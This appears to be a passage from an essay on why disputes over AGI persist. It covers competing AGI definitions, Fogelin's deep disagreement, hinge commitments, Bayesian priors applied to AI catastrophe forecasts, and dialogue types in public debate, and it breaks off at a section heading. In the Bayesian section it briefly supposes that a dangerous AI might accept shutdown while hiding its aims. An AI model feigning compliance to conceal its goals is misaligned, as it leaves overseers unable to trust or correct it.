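### What the main definitions imply

Definitions can reach opposite verdicts on the same machine even when nobody disputes what it can do.

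At the launch, OpenAI offered no direct evidence that Astra meets its charter's standard for AGI, which is outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* notes that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks. The definition itself is also a problem because, as Johnson points out, what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. If nurses' pay doubled, nursing would make up a larger share of valuable work, and a machine that can't nurse would be further from AGI even though its abilities were the same.

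*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 framework from researchers at Google DeepMind, avoids a single threshold by rating separately how many kinds of task a system can do and how well it does them. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman at a narrow set of tasks, while an early chatbot was mediocre at a wide range. Performance levels run from "emerging", about as good as an unskilled person, through "competent", at least as good as the median skilled adult, to "superhuman". The paper classes ChatGPT and its 2023 rivals as emerging AGI. On this scale, the useful question about Astra is how high it ranks and on which tasks.

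Dan Hendrycks and co-authors proposed a stricter standard in 2025, under which an AI must match or exceed the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They divided human intelligence into ten broad abilities, including reasoning, memory and visual processing, and gave each a weight of 10 percent. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 percent, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored just under 60 percent. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories, an ability closely related to the question about learning on the job. Astra came out a year after GPT-5, so these scores don't show whether it meets the standard. Halperin thinks that by this kind of standard "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". As an example, he cited spending three hours supervising an AI as it moved his playlists to Spotify, but the model was the older GPT-5.6.

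At the other extreme, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig of Stanford declared in 2023 that AGI was already here, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. Language and other abilities don't separate as cleanly in a language model as they do in people. Musser explains that someone with brain damage can lose language and still do mathematics or play chess.

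| Definition | Main requirement | Verdict on systems of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Not shown |
| DeepMind's levels | Breadth and performance, rated separately | AGI since 2023 at the lowest level; higher levels need measuring |
| Hendrycks and co-authors | Matches a well-educated adult across ten abilities | No for GPT-5; Astra needs a new score |
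| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Handles an open-ended range of tasks | Yes, since 2023 |
| Huang, March 2026 | Can create a $1 billion company | Yes, according to Huang; still hypothetical, according to the analyst Gil Luria |

These verdicts rest on different definitions of AGI, so they don't contradict one another. Someone who knows that Astra meets one definition still knows little about whether it meets the others.

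### Why the word is worth fighting over

For several years a contract made the meaning of AGI a legal question. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its main early backer, excluded AGI from the technology Microsoft could use and let OpenAI's board decide when the company had reached it. An early declaration would have favored OpenAI at Microsoft's expense, so both companies had reason to care about the definition, which helps explain the $100 billion profit test in the leaked agreement. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. By September 2026, Brockman was telling reporters that the term no longer had any effect under the contract.

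Chalmers uses contracts as an example of a verbal dispute that people can't set aside, since somebody has to know whether the terms have been met. While the clause was in force, both companies had good reason to argue over the definition of AGI. After it was removed, Brockman could welcome the AGI era without starting a fight with Microsoft, and anyone who disagreed had no panel to appeal to.

Money is a less formal reason to fight over the word. If AGI has arrived, the chips and data centers that produced it look like a better investment, which is why Marcus asked about Huang's incentives. But there is little evidence from the markets that the label itself is worth much. On the first trading day after Huang's post, shares in the data center company CoreWeave rose 15 percent while Nvidia's fell 2 percent. Luria attributed the gains among companies that depend on OpenAI to Astra's quality,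 which had put OpenAI back in the lead for the first time in about a year. Investors could have recognized that quality without deciding whether Astra was AGI.

The term "AGI" may have more influence on politics. Hanna and Bender argue that promises of AGI help motivate both the Stargate data center project and attempts to limit regulation, such as the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives passed in 2025. They want people to stop giving the term credence. Johnson's objection is also partly political. She asks why economic value should define general intelligence when care and ethical judgment also matter. These are metalinguistic negotiations in Plunkett and Sundell's sense. Hanna, Bender and Johnson all understand what OpenAI's charter says, and a clearer statement of it would not satisfy them.

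Brockman's position is harder to classify because he left the decision to the reader and didn't defend any rule for using the word. A critic can show that Astra fails a particular test, but Brockman has not said that it needs to pass that test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went further and called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", even though it is the goal in his company's charter.

### Moving the goalposts

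Both sides are accused of changing the standard once it becomes inconvenient. Musser says that AI researchers used to redraw the boundary between machine and human after every advance, such as programs winning at chess and Go, but that the leading labs now try to erase it.

Changing a test is sometimes reasonable. People once thought that playing chess well required general intelligence, and they were right to drop chess as a test when chess programs showed that it didn't. People can defend dropping the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950 in the same way. As Brockman recounts, Turing thought "intelligent" was too poorly defined to argue about, so he tried to ban the word by asking instead whether people could tell a machine from a human in conversation. Stratechery's interviewer says AI passed that point long ago, yet people kept arguing, because many of them decided that conversation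 had been a poor proxy for what they cared about.

The defense works only if the critic can say what the old test was supposed to detect and why passing it did not demonstrate that ability. It is weaker when no human could meet the new standard. Walsh doubts that Astra has matched "all human cognitive capabilities", but no single person has all of those either. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence or are asking whether the machine has a soul.

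Supporters of the September claims have weakened their standards for AGI or abandoned them. Huang dropped his $1 billion company standard within six months and didn't replace it. OpenAI has changed its definition from outperforming humans at most valuable work, which someone could at least try to measure, to being "generally smarter than humans", and Brockman then called AGI a spiritual concept. Writing a standard down in advance, as Marcus and the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage did with their list of ten tasks, makes such changes easier to spot, but it can't make anyone else accept the standard.

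### Is the concept incoherent?

The many conflicting definitions of "AGI" might suggest that the term means nothing. Hanna and Bender say it doesn't refer to any particular technology that is about to arrive, and Johnson concludes that nobody can properly judge whether Astra qualifies. But the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argues that a vague destination can be clear from far away and blurry up close. Drivers a hundred miles from a large city all agree on which way it lies, but may disagree in the suburbs about whether they have arrived. Their disagreement doesn't show that the city is imaginary or that they were wrong to follow the signs.

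Ordinary language supports Irving. "Tall" has no sharp boundary, and people argue about borderline cases, yet nobody thinks the word is meaningless. "AGI" has clear cases too. Everyone agrees that a chess program is not AGI, and nearly everyone who accepts the term would apply it to a machine that could do any job at least as well as the best human. Brockman's experience also fits the comparison. He told Stratechery that OpenAI's founders expected a moment that everyone would recognize as the arrival of AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all".

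The term AGI is vague, but its definitions can also describe different goals. In 2023, Agüera y Arcas counted a barely articulate chatbot as AGI. Bach might reject a machine that outperformed every human at every task if it still had to read the whole internet first. More progress of the present kind would not settle their disagreement, because they are using different criteria. When AI was much less capable, progress toward breadth, efficiency, economic value and human-level skill looked roughly the same, so people could use one word for all of them without noticing the differences.

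Chalmers also describes verbal agreement, where people accept the same sentence only because they understand it differently. Two researchers who said in 2010 that AGI was decades away may have agreed about very little. Irving's reply shows that the word could still be useful to them, since a rough direction is enough for deciding whether to prepare for much more capable machines. But to decide whether a particular model can do a nurse's job or needs tighter security, people have to name the ability they are worried about.

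## Deep disagreement and hinge commitments

People who have clarified what they mean by "AGI" and know the evidence well still disagree about what AI will do. Some philosophers would call this a deep disagreement, in which the parties lack the shared background that argument needs, so better arguments won't bring them together. If the dispute over AI catastrophe is like that, more debate may be a waste of effort. A more ordinary explanation is that the two sides started with very different probabilities and have reasoned correctly from them.

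### Fogelin's argument

The philosophical debate about deep disagreement began with Fogelin's *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985), which imagines two people on a shopping trip. One explains that he is taking a certain road because he wants to pick up the fish last. His companion suggests leaving the supermarket until last instead, or the ice cream will melt. He objects that the traffic there is terrible at this time of day, and the companion points out that it is Saturday. Each remark counts as a reason because both people know the local roads, prefer fresh fish to rotten fish and want their ice cream frozen. They couldn't argue without this shared background, which neither of them mentions.

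They also need to agree on how to settle a disagreement. Two baseball fans who disagree about which player hit more triples last year can look it up. If one of them asked why anybody should trust record books, the other would not know how to continue. Fogelin calls an exchange "normal" when the parties share beliefs, preferences and procedures. He thinks even insults depend on this common ground, because calling someone pig-headed accuses them of resisting reasons whose force they would admit if they had less at stake.

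His argument then has four steps:

1. People can argue only if they share a background of beliefs, preferences and ways of settling disagreements.
2. In some disputes the parties disagree about that background itself. Fogelin calls the commitments that clash "framework propositions".
3. Argument therefore cannot resolve those disputes.
4. No other rational procedure can resolve them either.

Fogelin supports the second step with the dispute over affirmative action quotas. Opponents say that quotas are unfair to individuals, because some who benefit never suffered from prejudice and some who lose out never gained from it. Supporters reply that the prejudice targeted a group, which therefore has a claim against the group responsible. The two sides can agree on every historical fact and statistic and still differ over whether only individuals can have moral claims. Fogelin admits that he sees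 no way to settle that question.

Fogelin doubts that bringing the framework propositions into the open and arguing about them directly would work. He uses abortion as an example. The belief that a soul enters the egg at conception belongs to a tradition of revelation and faith, in which many beliefs, examples and ways of living support one another. When a critic asks for the reason behind one part of this system, a believer will answer by citing another part.

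Fogelin doesn't claim that deep disagreements are common. A dispute can be heated without being deep, and it can drag on just because somebody is stubborn. Deep disagreement on one question also needn't prevent useful discussion of another. For example, a person who thinks conservation is impious because the second coming is near may still be worth consulting about short-term leases.

Fogelin's move from the third step to the fourth needs more support, since people might have some rational response to a dispute other than winning it by argument. Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, explains that the third step can mean two things. Epistemologists usually take Fogelin to mean that framework propositions are a special kind of claim that reasons cannot reach. Argumentation theorists take the problem to be a lack of common ground, whatever the missing beliefs are. If the argumentation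 theorists are right, depth is a matter of degree, because two people can have more or less in common. Fogelin himself says that argument becomes impossible "to the extent" that the context stops being normal.

His conclusion also raises the danger, discussed in The Philosophers' Magazine, that people may feel entitled to use propaganda or manipulation once reasons run out. Fogelin asks why they should wait until then rather than start with persuasion. He answers that someone who offers an argument, unlike someone who uses propaganda, claims that the listener can accept its grounds, and the listener can hold them to that claim.

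### What a hinge commitment is

Fogelin took his main idea from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *On Certainty*, notes Wittgenstein wrote at the end of his life. Wittgenstein observed that people can question one thing only while they take other things for granted, just as a door can turn only if its hinges stay fixed. His examples are mundane: that I have hands, that my name is what I think it is, that I have never been to the moon.

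*Wittgensteinian Hinge Epistemology and Deep Disagreement* (Pritchard 2021) describes four features of hinge commitments that matter for disagreement. People are as certain of them as they are of anything. They cannot choose whether to hold them, as they could an assumption or a hypothesis. They rarely state them, and show them mainly in how they act. The commitments also don't respond directly to reasons. I could look at my hands to check that they are there, but normally I am no more certain of my eyesight than of my hands, so looking adds nothing. A student may be impressed by a philosophical argument that nobody can prove they have hands, but will still use their hands to take notes on it.

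Hinges cause disputes only when people have different ones. A person who grows up in a community where God's existence is treated as an obvious fact may have religious hinges that a person from a secular family lacks. In an example from The Philosophers' Magazine, a creationist thinks the Earth is a few thousand years old and a scientist thinks it is billions. Their disagreement soon spreads to the origin of human beings, and then to whether carbon dating is reliable. If the Bible's reliability is a hinge for the creationist, fossils can't count against it, because the creationist uses the Bible to decide how much fossils prove.

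Most stubborn convictions are not hinges. Evidence can still change a strong belief. Someone can be 99.9 percent sure that no current AI system could run a hospital and still know exactly what would prove them wrong. Values are not normally hinges either, although some hinges may concern values. People compare their values, trade one off against another and defend them to critics, whereas a hinge normally goes unstated.

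Prior probabilities are further still from hinges, because a prior is a starting point that a person expects to revise. The exception is a prior of exactly zero or one. Under Bayes' rule, odds of zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still zero, so no evidence can change the mind of a person who starts there. Even a prior of 0.1 percent can rise above 90 percent with enough evidence. A person with a prior of zero has still considered the claim and assigned it a number, which people rarely do with a hinge.

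These differences suggest a rough test, which is to ask what evidence would lead a person to give up the commitment and check whether they or people like them have ever done so. People can be wrong about what would change their minds, and the test can't detect a hinge that would shift only slowly, as a result of other changes.

### Can hinges change for good reasons?

Pritchard thinks they can, though only indirectly. He argues that every particular hinge expresses one general commitment, the "über hinge" that we are not radically and fundamentally mistaken in our beliefs. Which particular claims it makes certain depends on what else a person believes. "I have never been to the moon" is a hinge for people today. If space travel became routine, a person might wonder about it, just as Pritchard might wonder whether his family once drove through Norwich when he was a child. Similarly, a patient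 who wakes up in hospital after a serious car crash can reasonably check whether they still have both hands.

Pritchard concludes that people can resolve a clash of hinges rationally, but only indirectly, since attacking the hinge itself is useless. People who understand each other at all must share many beliefs and hinges, and they can use these to change each other's ordinary beliefs. When enough of those have changed, the disputed hinge may no longer be a hinge. For example, a philosophical argument would probably not persuade someone who takes it for granted that only living things can have goals. But after several years of working with software that plans and works around obstacles, they might come to treat whether it has goals as an ordinary question, to which the answer could still be no. Anyone who tries this approach on an opponent also exposes their own beliefs to change.

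It is doubtful that this works for every clash of hinges. Gariazzo (2025), in *Against Pritchard's refutation of epistemic relativism*, points out that the moon and hospital cases each involve one person whose circumstances change, not two people who disagree. A better case is the dispute between Galileo and Cardinal Bellarmine over whether the Sun goes around the Earth. Gariazzo accepts that Bellarmine could have rationally adopted Galileo's view if he had lived long enough, but argues that this dispute has features that other deep disagreements may lack. Pritchard could guarantee agreement by requiring more of a rational person, but then he would be assuming what he set out to prove. If he requires less, indirect argument may never resolve some disputes.

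Other philosophers think Pritchard concedes too much by treating hinges as beyond direct argument. Bondy and Godden's *Introduction* (2021) to a collection of papers on disagreement summarizes Harvey Siegel's view that people can challenge and defend any coherent claim, and that good arguments about supposed hinges are common. The affirmative action example supports Siegel, since people change their minds about whether groups have moral claims and give reasons when they do. The example of having hands supports Pritchard, so it may be a mistake to expect one theory to cover both cases.

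Pritchard has since revised his account of which disagreements are deep. Gariazzo reports that Pritchard now thinks deep disagreements concern, directly or indirectly, questions of value that matter greatly to the people involved, and that nobody could disagree deeply about whether they have hands. In the AI debate, the concerned and the skeptical mostly agree that human extinction would be terrible, so a dispute about how likely it is might not be deep in this newer sense. But a dispute about whether it would be bad for machines to replace humans as the main force shaping the future could well be deep.

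### Agreeing to suspend judgment

Richard Feldman attacks Fogelin's fourth step in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*. He imagines two people who disagree about who won baseball's 1955 World Series. One finds support in a trusted encyclopedia, the other in an equally trusted source. He argues that both should suspend judgment until they learn which source is wrong. This would resolve their disagreement but not the issue, because neither would still believe what the other denies.

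Feldman argues that framework propositions are no different from other propositions. A person's total evidence must support the proposition that groups have moral claims, count against it or be neutral. Two people who compare their evidence should therefore both believe the proposition, both reject it or both suspend judgment. If they can't agree on what the evidence supports, they can discuss that question, and suspend judgment about it too if neither has the better case. Real people often refuse to do this, but that is no objection to Feldman's argument, which is about what they ought to do.

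Joint suspension of judgment can resolve a disagreement in the strict sense, provided both people accept the same reasons for it. Henderson objects that Fogelin had a different kind of resolution in mind, since he was asking how people could gain enough common ground to argue productively. Two people who have each stopped believing something may have no more in common than before, and so be no better able to argue productively about the next question.

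Feldman's proposal is also harder to apply when people hold probabilities instead of plain beliefs. He says they can resolve a disagreement by adopting the same degree of belief, but he doesn't say how to find it. Suppose one person puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1 percent and another puts it at 25 percent. The simple average is about 12.6 percent. If they instead average the odds, by multiplying them and taking the square root, they get about 1.8 percent. The first answer is seven times the second, so choosing between them could restart the argument. Even if they agreed on a number, they would still have to decide what to do about it. Feldman accepts that governments have to act on questions where the evidence calls for suspended judgment.

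Klemens Kappel gives the opposite advice, according to Bondy and Godden. Disagreement normally gives people a reason to become less confident, because it suggests that they may have misjudged the evidence. Kappel argues that this reason disappears in a deep disagreement. If an opponent rejects my method, their different answer doesn't suggest that I applied it badly. That is a fair point about errors in applying a method, but it doesn't show that the method is sound. A forecaster who learns that many careful people distrust a method still has a reason to check it.

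### Is "deep" a useful word?

One can argue that every real disagreement is deep. Suppose Ann tells Ben that an AI model is unsafe because it failed a test and any model that fails that test is unsafe. If Ben already accepts both claims, he was committed to Ann's conclusion all along and had only forgotten something or misunderstood her. If he rejects one of them, they now have a second thing to disagree about. Argument can therefore reveal how far a disagreement extends, but only some shared experience of the facts can end it, as when two people who disagree about whether a house has a fireplace go into the living room and look.

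Argument can be more effective than this view implies, because people often fail to notice what follows from things they accept. A mathematician who accepts every axiom but doubts a theorem can be persuaded by a proof, even if they understood the question all along. But the point about shared experience does help explain why the AI dispute persists. Nobody can observe the year 2100 now, so the two sides have to argue about which present observations would be a good substitute.

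Melchior (2024), in *The Methodologically Flawed Discussion about Deep Disagreement*, would drop the term "deep disagreement". He argues that Fogelin introduced it as a technical term, and that philosophers have since treated it as an everyday concept like knowledge, testing each definition against their intuitions. They also switch between calling a disagreement deep because it is hard to resolve and calling it deep because it is about a profound subject. Abortion is a profound subject, but that doesn't show that the dispute over it can't be resolved rationally.

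Melchior contrasts theories about hinges with a rival account from Michael Lynch, who thinks that deep disagreements are about basic principles of method. Lynch sets four conditions:

- The parties share a goal, such as finding the truth.
- Their principles recommend different methods, which can lead to incompatible beliefs.
- They accept no further principle that would settle the matter.
- Each can defend their own principle only by reasoning that already relies on it.

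A disagreement over religious hinges might not meet these conditions, and a disagreement over method might not involve hinges. Melchior therefore wants philosophers to use separate names for disagreements about hinges, disagreements about principles, and rationally irresolvable disagreements.

Newspapers and books used the phrase "deep disagreement" long before Fogelin did, so it is less technical than Melchior suggests. His advice is still sound, and it resembles Chalmers's method for verbal disputes. If we stop using the word "deep" in the argument about AI, we can ask separately whether the two sides have different hinges, whether they use different methods, and whether anything could rationally bring them together, since the answer to one question need not settle the others.

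### Rival camps

Some disputes stay unresolved because the people in them have become enemies. Almagro (2024), in *Deep disagreement and deep conflict*, distinguishes this problem from disagreement about standards. If one person judges a vaccine's safety by what friends say and another by systematic studies, their argument turns into one about what counts as good evidence, which makes it a deep disagreement in Almagro's sense. It could still go well, because one of them might persuade the other to adopt a better standard, or both might improve their own, as scientists often do.

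In a deep conflict, by contrast, people see the dispute as "us" against "them". They blame the other side for harm and tend to reject whatever it says. Almagro thinks so many political arguments are fruitless because of deep conflict, not a clash of standards. The two problems can occur together or separately, and they need different treatment. For example, explaining a statistical method won't help somebody who rejects it because of who uses it.

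Parts of the public argument about AI look like deep conflict. Andreessen's attack on the motives of pessimists gives his readers a reason to ignore them before hearing their arguments. But hostility doesn't explain every case. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, had skeptical and concerned forecasters spend eight weeks examining their disagreement together. It reports that each group could summarize the other's arguments well, and that many skeptics considered their own estimates of the risk worryingly high. One would not expect either from people in a deep conflict, yet the groups barely converged.

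### Three possible hinges in the AGI dispute

Philosophers have seldom looked for real examples of deep disagreement. Bondy and Godden mention a paper by Ben Martin, who finds this surprising because Fogelin's claim was about actual arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's project is a good place to look, because it traced much of the disagreement about AI to more general differences in worldview. The skeptics relied on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to less intelligent ones. The two groups also disagreed about how far to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

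#### The world usually changes slowly

Someone who thinks change is usually slow will doubt that AI could wipe out humanity within a few decades. But "usually" allows for exceptions, which suggests this belief is a generalization from experience and not a hinge commitment. People also revise it. For example, AI's progress in mathematics led Patel to expect advanced AI much sooner.

Fast progress in AI alone would not refute the assumption, though. An economist who expects businesses to adopt AI slowly, like many of those Karger and colleagues surveyed, could watch AI surpass mathematicians and still expect the rest of the world to change slowly. Changing that economist's mind would take evidence from outside the laboratory, such as a sudden jump in productivity or whole industries reorganizing within a year or two. Such evidence is easy to imagine, and the economist would have no obvious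 reason to ignore it.

The assumption also limits what skeptics expect by a certain date more than what they think can ever happen. When the Institute asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of bad outcomes, the two groups' forecasts came much closer together. A stronger candidate for a hinge may be the belief that the human world will still be there when we are old. People seldom state this belief, but they show their certainty by paying into pensions. However, the skeptics in the project assigned a probability to losing that world and spent weeks discussing whether the number was right, which people don't do with their hinges.

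#### A more intelligent species displaces others

The concerned forecasters pointed to the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. They reasoned that if intelligence gave humans that power over other animals, humanity's prospects are grim once AI is much more capable than people.

Critics can dispute this analogy. Many less intelligent species have survived alongside humans, and some, such as rats, have benefited from it. Humans needed land and food that other animals were using, whereas it isn't clear what an AI system would need. And AI is not a species, so it may lack the drives that evolution gave to animals. These are ordinary objections, and someone concerned about AI can answer them or concede. For example, they might reply that humans seldom set out to exterminate the animals they displaced, so a machine could be dangerous without any drive to dominate.

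It is harder to say what observation would lead a concerned person to abandon the analogy. The prediction is about machines far more capable than people, so someone who accepts it can say that years of good behavior from weaker systems were to be expected. Unlike a creationist explaining away fossils, the concerned person has a theory that predicted in advance that weak systems would be safe, or at least controllable. And the theory can be tested, since the analogy would fail if AI far surpassed humans in every field and for decades showed no tendency to push them aside. But this decisive test comes late, and concerned people think humanity may not survive it.

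#### Long chains of theory are good evidence

This difference comes closest to what Lynch means by a deep disagreement, because it is about method. The concerned were more willing to rely on arguments with several logical steps, while the skeptics tended to doubt that such arguments help predict the future.

Skeptics distrust long chains of probability estimates partly because small errors multiply, and both sides accept that arithmetic. Suppose a catastrophe requires six things to happen, and a concerned forecaster gives each a probability of 80 percent, assuming the earlier ones have happened. The probability of all six is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26 percent. If a skeptic gives each step 32 percent, the result is about 0.1 percent. Moderate disagreement at every step can therefore produce answers that differ by a factor of more than 200. Concerned forecasters can reply that there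 may be several routes to catastrophe, in which case the probability of one route understates the total.

So far, this is a normal argument in Fogelin's sense. It becomes less normal when the two sides try to justify their general attitudes. A skeptic may say that elaborate theoretical forecasts have a poor record, which assumes that past records are a good guide to this case. A concerned person may answer that we can learn little from records about an unprecedented event, which is itself a theoretical argument. Each relies on the kind of evidence the other trusts less, much as in Lynch's fourth condition.

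His third condition fits less well, because both sides accept that a good method should produce accurate forecasts. Many of the questions in the Institute's project will have answers by 2030, which may show whose approach works better over a few years. The Institute leaves open how much a good record to 2030 should count in favor of a forecast for 2100. Still, the groups differed in how much weight they gave to theory, which a person can change gradually, and neither treated its attitude as beyond question. Skeptics accept long chains of reasoning in mathematics, and concerned people reject some long arguments.

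None of the three candidates qualifies as a hinge in Pritchard's sense. Forecasters stated them openly, argued about them and held them with some reservations. Participants in both groups also named events that could happen by 2030 and would change their risk estimates, although the events they examined would leave most of the gap between the groups. People don't usually mention their hinges, so the project can't rule out that some went unstated. It does show that the differences the forecasters could identify are the kind that evidence can affect.

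### The same evidence, unequal priors

Bayes' rule can explain lasting disagreement without hinge commitments. Before the project's participants began working together, the median skeptic put the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1 percent, and the median concerned participant put it at 25 percent. Suppose two people with these estimates learn of a discovery that both consider ten times more likely if the catastrophe is coming than if it isn't.

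The skeptical person's odds start at 1 to 999. Multiplying them by ten gives 10 to 999, a probability of about 1 percent. The concerned person's odds start at 1 to 3 and become 10 to 3, or about 77 percent. Both multiplied their odds by ten, so in that sense they learned equally much from the discovery, but the gap between them grew from about 25 percentage points to about 76.

The table continues the example with further discoveries of the same strength, each independent of the others.

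| Discoveries so far | Skeptical estimate (%) | Concerned estimate (%) | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 25.0 | 24.9 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 76.9 | 75.9 |
| 2 | 9.1 | 97.1 | 88.0 |
| 3 | 50.0 | 99.7 | 49.7 |
| 4 | 90.9 | 99.97 | 9.1 |

The gap between their probabilities widens before it narrows. After two discoveries, the concerned person is nearly certain of catastrophe and the skeptical person still thinks it unlikely, though neither has made a mistake. Two more discoveries bring them close together. Throughout, the concerned person's odds are 333 times the skeptical person's. The gap in percentage points changes only because probabilities can't go above 100 percent.

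By contrast, a single piece of reassuring evidence could remove most of the gap. If the first discovery were ten times more likely without a coming catastrophe, the concerned estimate would fall from 25 to about 3 percent and the skeptical one to 0.01 percent. So how quickly two reasonable people converge can depend on which of them is right.

Unequal priors can therefore make a dispute look deep, and they help explain why the parties become exasperated. The same news that takes the concerned person from thinking catastrophe unlikely to thinking it probable moves the skeptical person by less than one percentage point. Calling the skeptical person pig-headed would be natural but, by Fogelin's account of that word, unfair, because both people have given the evidence exactly the same force.

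The example gives both people the same likelihood ratio, but real opponents often disagree about the ratio itself. Suppose a new AI system lets its operators shut it down whenever they like. A skeptical person may think this is ten times more likely if AI will not cause a catastrophe than if it will, and lower their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1 to 0.01 percent. A concerned person may think that a dangerous system would also comply, either because it was still too weak to resist or because it was hiding its aims, so their likelihood ratio is one and their estimate stays at 25 percent. The concerned person's odds go from 333 times the skeptical person's to 3,330 times. More evidence of this kind would never bring their estimates together.

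A defender of the Bayesian explanation can say that this is still a difference in priors, because the two people give different prior probabilities to the more specific idea that a dangerous system would hide its aims. They could then look for evidence about that idea. This is often the right way to proceed, because it replaces a vague complaint about how the other side reads the evidence with a question that researchers can study. But the two people may disagree about the likelihood ratios for the new evidence too.

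Disagreements about method are harder to describe in these terms. Bayes' rule is a way to revise a probability, but it doesn't determine the initial one. Someone who starts from the long record of gradual change will arrive at a much lower prior than someone who starts from the extinction of large mammals. If, as Feldman holds, any body of evidence supports only one reasonable response, then at least one of these people is making a mistake, but Bayes' rule can't be used to determine which.

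The rule, in its standard form, also has no place for theoretical arguments. It assumes that people already see everything that follows from their beliefs, so a new argument should teach them nothing. Real people do learn from arguments, and the two groups of forecasters disagreed about how much they should learn from long ones. They have no likelihood ratio for such arguments that both sides accept. They could instead count how many past predictions based on long chains of reasoning came true, if they could first agree on which predictions to include.

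## Types of dialogue and the purpose of public debate

Two people who share plenty of background can still fail to resolve a disagreement because they want different things from the conversation. One may want to find out who is right, while the other wants to win over the audience, agree on a policy or make an opponent look foolish. In 1995 the argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe classified conversations by their purpose. Their classification helps explain why a public argument about AGI can serve a purpose even when neither speaker changes their mind.

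### Six types of dialogue

Walton and Krabbe define each type of dialogue by its starting situation, each party's goal and the goal of the dialogue as a whole. The table simplifies theirs, which Walton and Macagno (2007) reprint in *Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance and Textual Congruity*.

| Type | Starting situation | Aim of each party | Aim of the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Conflicting opinions | Persuade the other | Resolve the conflict by argument |
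| Inquiry | Nobody knows the answer | Find a proof or refute one | Increase knowledge and agreement |
| Negotiation | Conflicting interests and a need to cooperate | Get the best deal for oneself | Make a deal |
| Information-seeking | One party lacks information | Gain, pass on, show or hide knowledge | Spread knowledge and reveal positions |
| Deliberation | A need to act | Influence the decision | Reach a decision |
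| Quarrel | Antagonism | Hurt the other party and win in the eyes of onlookers | Reach a provisional peace |

The question of whether a new AI model is safe to release could come up in all six types of dialogue. Two engineers who disagree about it can try to persuade each other, while engineers who have no opinion yet can investigate it together. A journalist can ask the engineers for the test results. The company's board can deliberate about the release, and its lawyers can negotiate conditions with a regulator. Two former colleagues can use the subject to attack each other.

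The type of dialogue affects what counts as a good contribution. "I'll accept your safety test if you accept my release date" is a sensible offer in a negotiation, but it gives no reason to think the model is safe. Walton says in *Informal Logic* that each participant also has a duty to pursue their own goal and a duty to cooperate with the other party. In a persuasion dialogue, someone who tries to persuade an opponent but won't listen to the reply fulfills only the first duty.

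Few real conversations fit a single type. Krabbe and van Laar (2007), in *About Old and New Dialectic*, distinguish the activity people are engaged in from the ideal models a theorist can use to judge it. More than one model may apply, because people often try to do several things at once. For example, a podcast can inform listeners well even if it does little to resolve a dispute.

### Legitimate and illegitimate shifts

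A dialogue shift is a move from one type of dialogue to another. Many shifts are legitimate because they help the original dialogue along, as in two of Walton and Macagno's examples. In the first, a committee deciding whether to build a nuclear reactor stops to ask experts whether reactors are safe, then returns to its decision better informed. In the second, a contractor who wants to dig shallow foundations for a house says it is the owner's turn to give way, since the contractor gave way on the roof. The owner refuses to trade and asks what the official standards require. The parties can also agree to replace their original goal with a new one.

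A shift is illegitimate when one party changes the goal for their own benefit while the other still thinks they are pursuing the old one. Suppose a researcher asks an AI executive whether the company's next model is safe, and the executive answers that a competitor will build one anyway. That may be a good reason to build the model, but it isn't evidence that the model is safe. If the executive presents it as an answer, they have changed the question from whether the model is safe to whether to build it, without the researcher's agreement.

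Walton and Macagno also describe an argument about acid rain. Wilma says that reports exaggerate the problem and that action would cost too much. Bob points out that she is a director of a coal company. He suspects that she is protecting an interest while appearing to argue about the facts. His remark is a reason to check her claims, but it doesn't show that they are false. The same is true of Gary Marcus's question about Jensen Huang's financial incentive to announce AGI.

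### The Munk Debate

A staged debate mixes persuasion with features of a quarrel. According to Walton and Macagno, the speakers try to persuade a third party, and the rules let them attack each other more directly than they could in an ordinary persuasion dialogue.

On June 22, 2023, four AI researchers debated the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" before a sold-out hall in Toronto. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023), Max Tegmark of MIT and Yoshua Bengio of the research institute Mila argued for the motion, and Meta's Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argued against it. Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience supported the motion and 33 percent opposed it, and 92 percent said they might change their minds. Afterward, 64 percent supported it and 36 percent opposed it, and LeCun and Mitchell won because they had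 gained votes.

A summary published by Munk Debates (2023) says that only 3 percent of the audience changed their opinions, but 3 percent is the net change. The result would have been the same if 20 percent had switched to the skeptical side and 17 percent to the concerned side. A yes-or-no vote also doesn't count people who became less certain without changing sides. The final count is unreliable because the voting system broke down, so the organizers collected votes by email, and it is unclear how many people replied, as von Wendt (2023) explains in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*.

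Von Wendt, who admits to being heavily biased toward Bengio and Tegmark, noticed that their opponents disagreed with each other. LeCun thought superintelligence was possible but engineers would keep it under control. Mitchell thought it was not possible in the foreseeable future. If LeCun is right, safety depends on what engineers do, whereas Mitchell's argument would hold even if engineers were careless. In a persuasion dialogue, the two would have had plenty to discuss, but the motion put them on the same side, and neither could gain votes by arguing with the other.

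The debate could also mislead an attentive listener. Von Wendt first recorded Bengio as giving a 10 to 50 percent probability of existential catastrophe. Bengio replied that the figure was for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands at a workshop.

### Who changed their minds at Harvard

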